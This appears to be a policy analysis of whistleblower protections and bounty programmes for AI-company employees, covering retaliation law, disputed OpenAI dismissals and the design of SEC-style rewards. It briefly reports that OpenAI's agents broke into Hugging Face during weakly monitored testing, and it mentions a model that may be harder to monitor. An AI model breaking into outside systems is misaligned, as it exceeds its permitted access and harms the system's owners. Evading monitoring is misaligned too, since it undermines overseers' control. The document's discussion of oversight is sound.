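OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, two months before the scandal over its exit agreements. That October it published a Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report a problem and forbids retaliation. The company's *Preparedness Framework* refers employees who suspect a breach of the framework to the same policy, and commits OpenAI to investigating. In the variant of the suppressed cyber test where the company breaks a commitment, the tester could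 therefore use this channel without identifying a law that was broken.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation, regular updates to the board on substantial breaches, and a route to board members for reports about the officer's own conduct. That route matters because the officer now approves the company's Risk Reports, so an employee who thinks a Risk Report understates a test result is partly criticising the person who would normally receive the complaint.

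Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that point staff to ethics helplines. Because both belong to listed companies, federal law also requires their boards' audit committees to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. That rule would rarely help someone reporting a safety test result.

Outsiders know little about how most of these channels work. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only large developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI was still running its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2026, according to Gitau and colleagues. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and to keep their directors informed, but it doesn't require them to publish the channel's rules.

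It also matters whether the person who receives a report can stand up to those who want to release the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies had written down, so a company with a strong but undocumented safety office would have scored badly.

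Executives may also receive a warning and not act on it. Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. If this account is accurate, the warning reached people with the power to act, but they put the schedule first.

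An employee who isn't sure whether a finding is serious may want an outside opinion before reporting it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This suits general questions, such as whether a certain kind of safeguard tends to fail. It is less useful to a tester who wants to know whether particular transcripts show that a model is dangerous, because the expert would need to see the transcripts.

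### The contributing-factor test

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and usually doesn't have to give one. Few employers would write down that they fired someone for whistleblowing. Employees therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the timing of the dismissal, a manager's angry message, or milder treatment of colleagues who did what the employee was supposedly fired for.

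Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the employee must first show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not be the main reason. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. This is a much higher standard, which courts often describe as "highly probable". California uses the same two steps in SB 53 and in its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

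Suppose the tester in the cyber case reports the results to the state Attorney General, and the company fires the tester three weeks later for copying transcripts to a personal laptop. The tester produces a message from the day before the dismissal in which a manager complained about the report. That probably satisfies the first step, even if the copying broke the rules. The company must then show that it would have fired anyone who copied those files. That will be hard to show if two other engineers did the same and only got a warning.

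Many other employment laws require the employee to prove more. Someone who is fired after complaining of discrimination under the main federal civil rights law must show that they would have kept their job if they had not complained. The tester in the laptop example might well lose under that standard.

### *Murray v. UBS* and the employer's motive

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court clarified the first step. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that people on the trading desk were pressing him to skew it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards and said it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme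 Court unanimously held that he did not. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer bore them ill will.

The AI bill borrows its procedures from the same aviation law as Sarbanes-Oxley, so the ruling in *Murray* would very likely apply to it. An AI company might dismiss a tester without hostility, because managers sincerely fear that someone who went to a regulator once will do it again. Their sincerity would be no defence under *Murray* if the report to the regulator was protected.

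In February 2025, after the ruling, the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision to dismiss him. The court thought this let jurors find for Murray without deciding that his report had actually contributed. His case was still unresolved about 13 years after his dismissal in 2012, and an AI employee with a good case could face a similar wait.

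### The proposed 90-day presumption

To make the first step of proving retaliation easier, Gitau and colleagues would have courts presume it whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer can rebut the presumption. The federal bill does not contain this rule. They took the wording from a California law, SB 497, which applies to reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee in San Francisco who reports a violation of SB 53 can therefore already use the presumption if they sue under that section.

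The rule might be awkward for safety testers, because reporting dangers is their job. A tester who sends a supervisor one worrying result a month is always within 90 days of the last one. If each of those emails counted as a protected disclosure, the company would have to justify almost any dismissal of a tester. Some employees who expected to be fired might also file a hasty report to gain protection, and an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to dismiss someone. Still, a company that keeps decent records of poor performance or misconduct should be able to rebut the presumption, and it has far better access to those records than the employee does.

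Gitau and colleagues also want the federal bill to allow temporary court orders, as SB 53 does. For someone in Murray's position, keeping the job during the case might be worth more than an easier burden of proof.

None of this helps an employee whose disclosure the law did not protect. Whether the law protects the disclosure is decisive when the company says it dismissed the employee for making it, for example by sending information to an outsider. If the disclosure is protected, the company has more or less admitted retaliation; otherwise, the company has a lawful reason for the dismissal, and the employee needs to point to some other protected report. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI show how important it is whether a disclosure is protected.

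### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its team on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cited The Information as its source. Silicon UK noted that it was not clear at the time what the two were accused of leaking.

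Aschenbrenner later gave his account in a podcast interview, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and human resources officially warned him for doing so. The main official reason for his dismissal was a separate document of ideas he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. He said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

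An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. The company also said it had dealt with the security incident, and told the board about it, before he joined.

If a court believed Aschenbrenner about that remark, he would easily pass the contributing-factor test. OpenAI could hardly prove that it would have fired him anyway, since by his account it had said that the document alone would have led only to a warning. But Aschenbrenner is the only source for the remark, and his memo may not have been a protected disclosure. California's general law protected him only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke a law. The proposed federal act would cover the memo's subject, weak security, but perhaps not a report to outside directors. It would not protect him for sending the document to outside researchers.

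### The executive dismissed in January 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations, and doubted that the company could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called absolutely false. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

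On these facts, Beiermeister was objecting to a product that OpenAI had not yet launched. California's general law would protect her objections if she reasonably believed that the plan would break a law, such as a child-protection law, and had raised them with someone who had authority over her or over the problem. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would not apply, because the harm she feared fell far short of the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, she could argue that the danger to teenagers was substantial and specific, but OpenAI could reply that it still had time to address it.

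If her objections did count as protected, much would depend on when the colleague complained. Her case would be stronger if the complaint came after she began to oppose adult mode and OpenAI handled it more harshly than similar ones. An earlier complaint would help OpenAI. The public accounts don't settle when the colleague complained or whether OpenAI was harsher than in similar cases.

### What OpenAI said about the October 2026 dismissals

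Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three dismissed employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Agence France-Presse reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. But Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'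 firing of safety team members* that when OpenAI told Fortune about a pattern of misconduct, it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

On 9 October the company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company still gave no specific reason for them.

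More details came out later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages on the encrypted app Signal in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

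### What the three replied

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their cases differ a good deal.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the investigation. Korbak said he tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

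Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. He says he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

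OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which the article suggested might be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their own work. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised this accusation with them. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, since METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without seeing some confidential information.

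### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. Someone had just told The Information about Astra, and Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company can't check what its staff have told an outsider if the messages delete themselves. OpenAI had also tolerated much open criticism. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If OpenAI had wanted to dismiss people merely for speaking out, it could have dismissed many others.

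But Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI named their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason for dismissing them. If so, its statement that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns is true only in a narrow sense, since the two men were talking to those organisations about safety. A disappearing-messages setting does not show what the messages contained, and many people use it for privacy. If OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation, it is hard to see how Korbak broke a clear policy.

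Koch, whose organisation AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, makes the broader complaint that the dismissal conflicts with OpenAI's public support for independent evaluation. Sam Altman had called it a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after the accord, the company dismissed Korbak, its main technical contact with one such evaluator. OpenAI could fairly answer that promising access to evaluators does not let each employee decide what to tell them, but that answer would be stronger if the company had said which rule Korbak broke.

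Several facts that would settle the dispute are not public, including what the Signal messages contained, whether Greenblatt received any model designs, and which written policies OpenAI relied on. It would also help to know whether other employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs. Greenblatt could testify about what he was told, even if nobody still has the messages.

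### Were these protected disclosures?

Korbak's conversations with METR probably would not count as protected reports. He was doing authorised work, and California's general law, SB 53 and the proposed federal act all protect reports only to certain recipients. Those do not include an independent evaluator like METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for speaking too freely to METR, it may have acted unwisely without breaking any of these laws. Illinois protects some reports to a supervisor at an employer's contractor, but OpenAI is based in California.

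The same applies to anything Balesni told outside safety groups. His discussions with board members and executives are more promising, because they took place inside the company. He would need to show that he reported a danger or a violation and did not just argue for a policy. Suppose he told an executive that releasing a hard-to-monitor model would breach the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. That would count as a report of lawbreaking even if the executive already knew, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that section 1102.5 also protects reports of violations the employer knows about.

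Wang told an executive about her own mistake and about a fault in email access. Her report was honest, but by her account it did not concern a danger to the public or a breach of AI law. She had also warned on social media about the dangers of AI improving itself, but these laws do not generally protect public posts. The open letter can't have caused the dismissals, because the three sent it a week after they were dismissed.

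Any of the three might have made other reports that are not public. A stronger case could resemble the warning about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. An employee who told an executive that OpenAI was neglecting safeguards its framework required would have reported a violation to someone able to fix it. If OpenAI then dismissed that employee within 90 days, California law would presume retaliation, and the company would have to produce its evidence.

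### Later developments

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. As Constantin reports, they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the two employees' warning about monitoring.

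They asked for answers by 13 November, but a letter from members of the minority party has no legal force, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. None of the three employees appears to have sued. They still have time, since California generally allows three years for a claim under section 1102.5. If they sued, they could demand the file from OpenAI's investigation, including whatever the company found on their phones.

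## How a bounty for AI whistleblowers would work

Unlike compensation for retaliation, a bounty can go to a whistleblower who has not been punished. The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU offer no bounty, so an AI employee who wants one has to use a programme that Congress created for another purpose.

### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A Senate committee justified the large rewards on the grounds that people who tell the truth about their employer often risk "career suicide" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

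To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions above $1 million. The U.S. Code's *Securities whistleblower incentives and protection* defines original information as information that comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC doesn't already have from someone else. It also can't come exclusively from the press, a court hearing or a government investigation, unless the whistleblower was the source. A tester who ran the suppressed cyber test would have original information, while a colleague who read about the test in a newspaper would not. The tester would also have to come forward before investigators asked about the test, because the SEC doesn't treat an answer to its own questions as voluntary.

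The award is 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, and everyone who qualifies in the same case shares it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved the agency's staff a lot of time and won an award, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

If a 30 per cent award would come to $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30 per cent to a whistleblower who has done nothing wrong and has helped enough. In larger cases, it pays more for important information, help during the investigation and use of the company's internal channel, and less to people who took part in the misconduct, waited unreasonably long to report or interfered with internal reporting.

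Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer. The lawyer keeps the signed form and, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), must give SEC staff a copy if they ask for one before paying an award. The SEC can therefore learn the whistleblower's name without the employer learning it. A whistleblower who first reports by phone generally still has to complete the formal filing within 30 days of the call.

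Employees don't have to tell their employer before going to the SEC, but those who do can still count as the first to report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the SEC treats information as received on the day of the internal report if the employee also sends it to the SEC within 120 days. Suppose the tester tells the company's compliance office on 1 March and a colleague goes to the SEC on 1 April. The tester still counts as first if they file with the SEC by 29 June. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) also gives the employee credit if the company investigates the report and hands its findings to the SEC.

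### Tips and awards in the latest figures

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers, up from $60 million to 48 the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The average was about $2.4 million per person, but few whistleblowers receive close to that. Wang found that by August, when the year's awards totalled $88 million, three people had received nearly 90 per cent of the money and fourteen others had received less than $500,000 each.

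Most tips to the SEC earn no award. The agency received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, including about 12,000 from two people. Excluding those two, it received more than 300 tips for every person who was given an award that year. An insider with good evidence has a better chance than this ratio suggests, because many tips come from outsiders who have little. The outcomes of award claims are a better guide. In 2025 the SEC turned down 275 people who had applied for a share of the money from cases it had already won, nearly six times as many as it paid, often because its staff had never used their information.

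Awards also depend on how many cases the SEC brings. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 enforcement actions for fiscal 2026, down from 583 two years earlier. Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million over the same period. The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by such totals, but lower totals leave less money for whistleblowers, who receive a percentage of what the SEC collects.

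### Other American reward schemes

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices derivatives markets, runs a similar programme. In September 2026 it granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million, about as much as the SEC awarded in the whole year (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026). Two months later it awarded more than $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026).

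SEC and CFTC whistleblowers depend on the agency to take up their case. But under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated the government of money. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case. If it does, the whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25 per cent of what the government recovers. If it doesn't, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 per cent of the recovery. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

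This act could reach an AI developer that sells to the government. Suppose a federal agency pays $20 million for a model under a contract that requires the developer to disclose serious test results, and the developer falsely certifies that there are none. If a court found that the agency had lost all $20 million, the company would owe $60 million in damages and the tester might get $12 million. The company would argue that the agency received a working model and lost much less.

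The US vehicle-safety programme is a closer model for AI, because it rewards reports of physical danger. Congress created it in 2015 for employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of sanctions above $1 million, as the SEC does, but unlike the SEC it usually requires whistleblowers to report internally first if the company has a channel that protects them from retaliation. In 2021 the programme made its first award, more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was not dealing properly with faulty engines. The regulator could pay Kim because it had collected $81 million from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia under American law, which penalises carmakers that recall dangerous cars too late. No comparable federal law requires AI developers to recall dangerous models.

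### When the SEC programme reaches AI companies

An AI developer can break securities law by misleading investors about safety. The ban on fraud applies to private share sales as well as trading on stock exchanges. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which had never listed its shares, with deceiving investors about what its technology could do. Theranos had raised more than $700 million, but its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled for a penalty of $500,000, which is too small by itself to earn anyone a bounty.

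Suppose the company in the cyber test is raising money and tells investors that its new model passed every safety evaluation. The tester's results contradict this, so the tester could report the claim to the SEC. The agency would have to show that the truth would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Investors might care a great deal if the result could lead to lawsuits or keep the model off the market, even if tens of millions of dollars in damage looks trivial beside a large developer's valuation.

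If the company says nothing about the test, the tester has a much weaker case. Silence is generally not securities fraud unless the company had a duty to speak or the omission makes another statement misleading. A developer that never mentions cyber testing to its investors may be safer from the SEC than one that promotes its testing.

A stock-market listing would help the tester. A listed company must publish annual and quarterly reports and describe the main risks to its business, so a suppressed result is more likely to make one of its statements false. If its share price falls by a tenth on the day the result comes out, the company would struggle to argue that the result was immaterial to investors. The tester would also gain the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection from retaliation. These advantages are smaller at a conglomerate such as Google's parent, Alphabet, where one model's test result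 may have little effect on the group's value.

The SEC has brought few such cases. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) counted only one AI-related fraud case under the current chair by late March, although the agency has created a unit for fraud involving new technologies and made companies' claims about AI a priority for its inspectors. The law firm advises clients to guard against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what a product's AI can do. The company in the cyber test instead understated a dangerous ability, which investigators looking mainly for exaggeration could miss.

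### How large the penalty has to be

If a bounty is a share of a penalty, the whistleblower earns nothing when the law sets no penalty. In the version of the cyber test where the release is lawful, the company owes no fine, so the tester would earn no bounty however dangerous the reported result.

Where there is a penalty, it has to be large. Let S be the penalty, r the whistleblower's share and p the chance of success. The expected reward is p × r × S. If reporting costs the whistleblower an amount c in lost pay, equity and career prospects, money alone makes it worthwhile only if

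p × r × S > c.

Suppose reporting costs a whistleblower $2 million, about TIME's estimate of the equity Kokotajlo risked. With a 20 per cent chance of receiving 20 per cent of the penalty, the whistleblower can expect 4 per cent of it, so the penalty must exceed $50 million for the expected award to exceed the cost. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for about $1.1 billion across 348 actions, or roughly $3 million per action.

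A 20 per cent chance may be optimistic, because the agency has to open a case, win it, collect the money and accept that the tip contributed. If the whistleblower's lawyer takes a third of the award, as lawyers who work for a share often do, the penalty must exceed $75 million.

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows what a 20 per cent share of the maximum penalty would be worth under each law. The EU figure assumes a developer with a turnover of $5 billion.

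| Penalty | Reward if the case succeeds | Expected reward at p = 20% | Expected reward at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 maximum for one violation) | $200,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| $50 million | $10 million | $2 million | $500,000 |
| $150 million (AI Act maximum) | $30 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |

A bounty based on SB 53 would do almost nothing for a well-paid tester unless the company had committed dozens of violations. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, a single violation would earn no award, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million and SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The AI Act's maximum fines are large enough to support a bounty, though a regulator might impose far less.

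Few whistleblowers act for money alone, so a smaller reward may be enough for someone whose conscience already troubles them. Legal protection also lowers the reward needed. If a tester could rely on the courts to reduce their losses from $2 million to $500,000, the penalty would only have to exceed $12.5 million.

### Givati's model of the best reward

The calculation above gives the smallest reward that would persuade one employee to report. A legislature also has to consider how rewards affect the behaviour of companies, including those that obey the law. The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati published a model of this problem in 2016, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) applies its results to AI.

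In simplified form, the reasoning runs as follows. A company gains G by breaking the law. If it does so, there is a chance t that someone reports it and it pays the penalty S. If it obeys the law, there is still a chance f that it pays the same penalty because of a false report. Obeying the law is the better choice only if

(t − f) × S > G.

Suppose the company would gain $100 million by breaking the law, and the penalty is $400 million. If a guilty company has a 30 per cent chance of paying the penalty and an innocent one has a 2 per cent chance, breaking the law adds $112 million to the company's expected penalties, which is enough to deter it. Now suppose that a larger reward raises a guilty company's chance to 40 per cent, but the agency checks tips so badly that an innocent company's chance rises to 20 per cent. Breaking the law then adds only $80 million to expected penalties, so the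 company is better off doing it. The larger reward catches more guilty companies but deters less, because obeying the law offers less protection from a fine.

Givati found that the best reward rises with the company's expected gain from breaking the law, because deterring a more tempting offence requires a higher chance of detection. It also rises with how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Beri and Baker argue that both the gain and the loss are unusually high in AI, because a developer could gain a lead over its rivals, while a whistleblower may give up a lucrative career in a small industry where people know one another. They therefore suggest paying more than the SEC's 30 per cent, unless AI penalties are high enough to make up the difference. They also warn that companies might cite a very generous programme to argue against other rules, such as audits, so they think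 it may be better to expand a programme gradually.

The reward must stay below the penalty. Otherwise, a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the penalty, collect the larger reward and split the difference. With a penalty of $1 million and a reward of $5 million, they would have $4 million to share.

This limit makes the problem with small penalties worse. An employee for whom reporting would cost $2 million, with a 20 per cent chance of success, needs a reward of more than $10 million, and the penalty must be larger than the reward. For a single violation of SB 53, no percentage is both high enough to persuade this employee and low enough to rule out collusion. In practice the limit is somewhat looser, because a company that staged a violation would also damage its reputation and risk prosecution for fraud. But California would do better to raise the penalty than to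 rely on those risks.

### Alternatives to a share of the penalty

A fixed prize would not require a fine. An agency could pay $5 million for a report that led it to confirm a suppressed result, whether or not the company had broken a law, so even the tester in the lawful-release variant could earn a reward. If the tester had an even chance of convincing the agency, the expected reward would be $2.5 million, enough to cover a cost of $2 million.

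A prize without a penalty would invite collusion, as would a reward larger than the penalty. A manager could hide a result, let a friendly tester report it and take half the prize. Legislators could prevent this by charging the company more than the prize, but that charge would itself be a penalty for suppressing results. They would also have to define a suppressed result carefully, because a prize for every dangerous finding would pay testers to report results that the company was already handling properly.

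The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund that is financed by the sanctions it collects and that held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. An AI agency might go years without winning a large case, so it could fund its prizes with a levy on developers instead. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could finance ten $5 million prizes a year. Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, but the agency could raise the levy for any developer that it confirmed had suppressed results. The agency would have to run the fund itself, because few employees would trust a fund that their employer helped to manage.

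Compensation for lost equity would reduce the whistleblower's losses instead of adding a reward. An employee who lost $2 million in unvested shares after making a protected report would receive $2 million from the fund. Employees would not profit, so they would have little reason to invent a report. If the fund paid only after a successful case, an employee with a 20 per cent chance of success would have an expected payment of only $400,000. The fund would therefore have to pay anyone who had reasonable grounds for the report, even if the agency took no action. Officials would also need a way to value shares in a private company. They should use the price from before the report became public, because the report might lower it.

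The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical scheme called fine-insured bounties. The law would set a fine for each offence, and anyone who proved the offence in court would keep the fine. Potential offenders would have to carry insurance that covered it, so the fine could always be paid. This could suit AI because an insurer would want to see a developer's safety tests before setting the premium, and might find a suppressed result before any employee reported it.

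Under this scheme the whistleblower gets the whole fine, so with a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected payout from a fine of just over $10 million would cover a cost of $2 million. But a company could arrange for a friend to prove the offence before a real whistleblower does and then return the money. If the state kept part of every fine, this trick would be costly. Insurers might also refuse to cover fines large enough to deter a frontier developer, and legislators would still have to decide which conduct to fine.

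Of these alternatives, compensation for lost equity best suits the lawful-release variant. It does not require a fine, gives the company and the tester little to gain by colluding, and removes the largest cost that many AI employees face. It would do less for an outside tester, who has no shares to lose.

### Rules against abuse

The usual objection to bounties is that they attract false tips. In Givati's model, a false tip does little harm to compliance unless an innocent company pays a penalty. Unsuccessful tips still take up investigators' time, and Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year.

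SEC whistleblowers must declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. The agency can also permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. The ban punishes people for award claims rather than tips, and it doesn't stop all mass tipping. Two people sent about 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before.

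Schneier on Security's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* warns that companies could use AI to produce large numbers of tips about their competitors from public data, or to overwhelm the SEC with minor complaints so that it overlooks their misconduct. An AI bounty programme could limit this by paying only people with inside access, although it would then exclude independent researchers who discover a danger in a released model. Its tips would also be faster to check than the SEC's, because an agency with access to the model could often repeat the disputed test in days or weeks, while investigators may need years to reconstruct a fraud.

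A percentage reward can also tempt people to delay reporting while the penalty grows. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a programme paid whistleblowers 20 per cent of those penalties, one who waited 100 days could add up to $20 million to the reward.

The SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025, but it can't give a qualifying whistleblower less than 10 per cent of the penalty. That may not deter delay when the penalty grows daily. At $1 million a day, a whistleblower who reported on day 50 and got 30 per cent would receive $15 million, while one who waited until day 200 and got only 10 per cent would receive $20 million. An AI programme could remove this incentive to wait by basing the award only on the penalty that had built up by the time the whistleblower had enough evidence to report.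 The risk that a colleague will report first also discourages waiting, because the later whistleblower may have no original information left to report.

A company might instead pay employees to keep quiet. Schneier on Security raises the possibility that firms specialising in whistleblower cases could offer to drop their research for a "kill fee". Suppose a company faces a 20 per cent chance of a $150 million penalty, an expected loss of $30 million. If each potential whistleblower has an expected reward of $6 million and a cost of $2 million, they stand to gain $4 million by reporting. At that price, the company could buy the silence of at most seven people for less than its expected loss. A result that only two testers had seen would therefore be far cheaper to hide than one in a report read by 200 employees. An AI programme would need to ban such deals, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does.

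Rewards could also lead employees to bypass their company. The Justice Department's pilot programme, which began in 2024, pays people a share of assets forfeited because of their reports, but only for misconduct the government didn't know about. Debevoise points out that this encourages employees to report before their company does, possibly without telling it first. The SEC's 120-day rule works better here because employees who report internally first keep their place in the queue. For AI, 120 days is too long for a company to take to respond. Astra went from first warning to release in under a month, so an AI programme might keep the employee's place for 120 days but urge them to contact the agency before any planned release.

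The same delay would cause more trouble if an AI programme copied the SEC's rule for people whose job is to find misconduct. The SEC generally doesn't reward compliance staff or auditors for what they learn at work, because their employer already pays them to report it. According to the eCFR, they can still qualify 120 days after telling a supervisor or another suitable executive, or sooner if reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or if the company is obstructing an investigation. Beri and Baker similarly suggest that auditors and others who already have strong incentives to report might not need the full reward.

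Applying this rule to safety testers would exclude the people most likely to know about a suppressed result. The exception for financial injury would not clearly cover an attack on a power grid. Finding dangers and warning the company is part of a tester's job, so an AI programme could let testers claim a reward only once the company had rejected their warning, released the model or misreported the result.

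A bounty might reward people for leaking secrets, so a programme can require them to report confidentially to a single agency and refuse to pay anyone who gives technical details to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways to check that countries are following rules on large-scale AI, and specifies that the reporting should be narrow in scope and not public. The agency would also need good security, since a collection of every developer's most dangerous test results would be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce that risk by paying the full reward to whistleblowers who describe test transcripts without copying them, then inspecting the transcripts on the company's premises.

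## Studies of whether protections and rewards bring out true reports

The case for protections and bounties assumes that some people who would otherwise have stayed silent will report, and that most of their reports will be true. AI companies have had too few whistleblowers to test either assumption, so the evidence comes from older industries, mainly finance and health care.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

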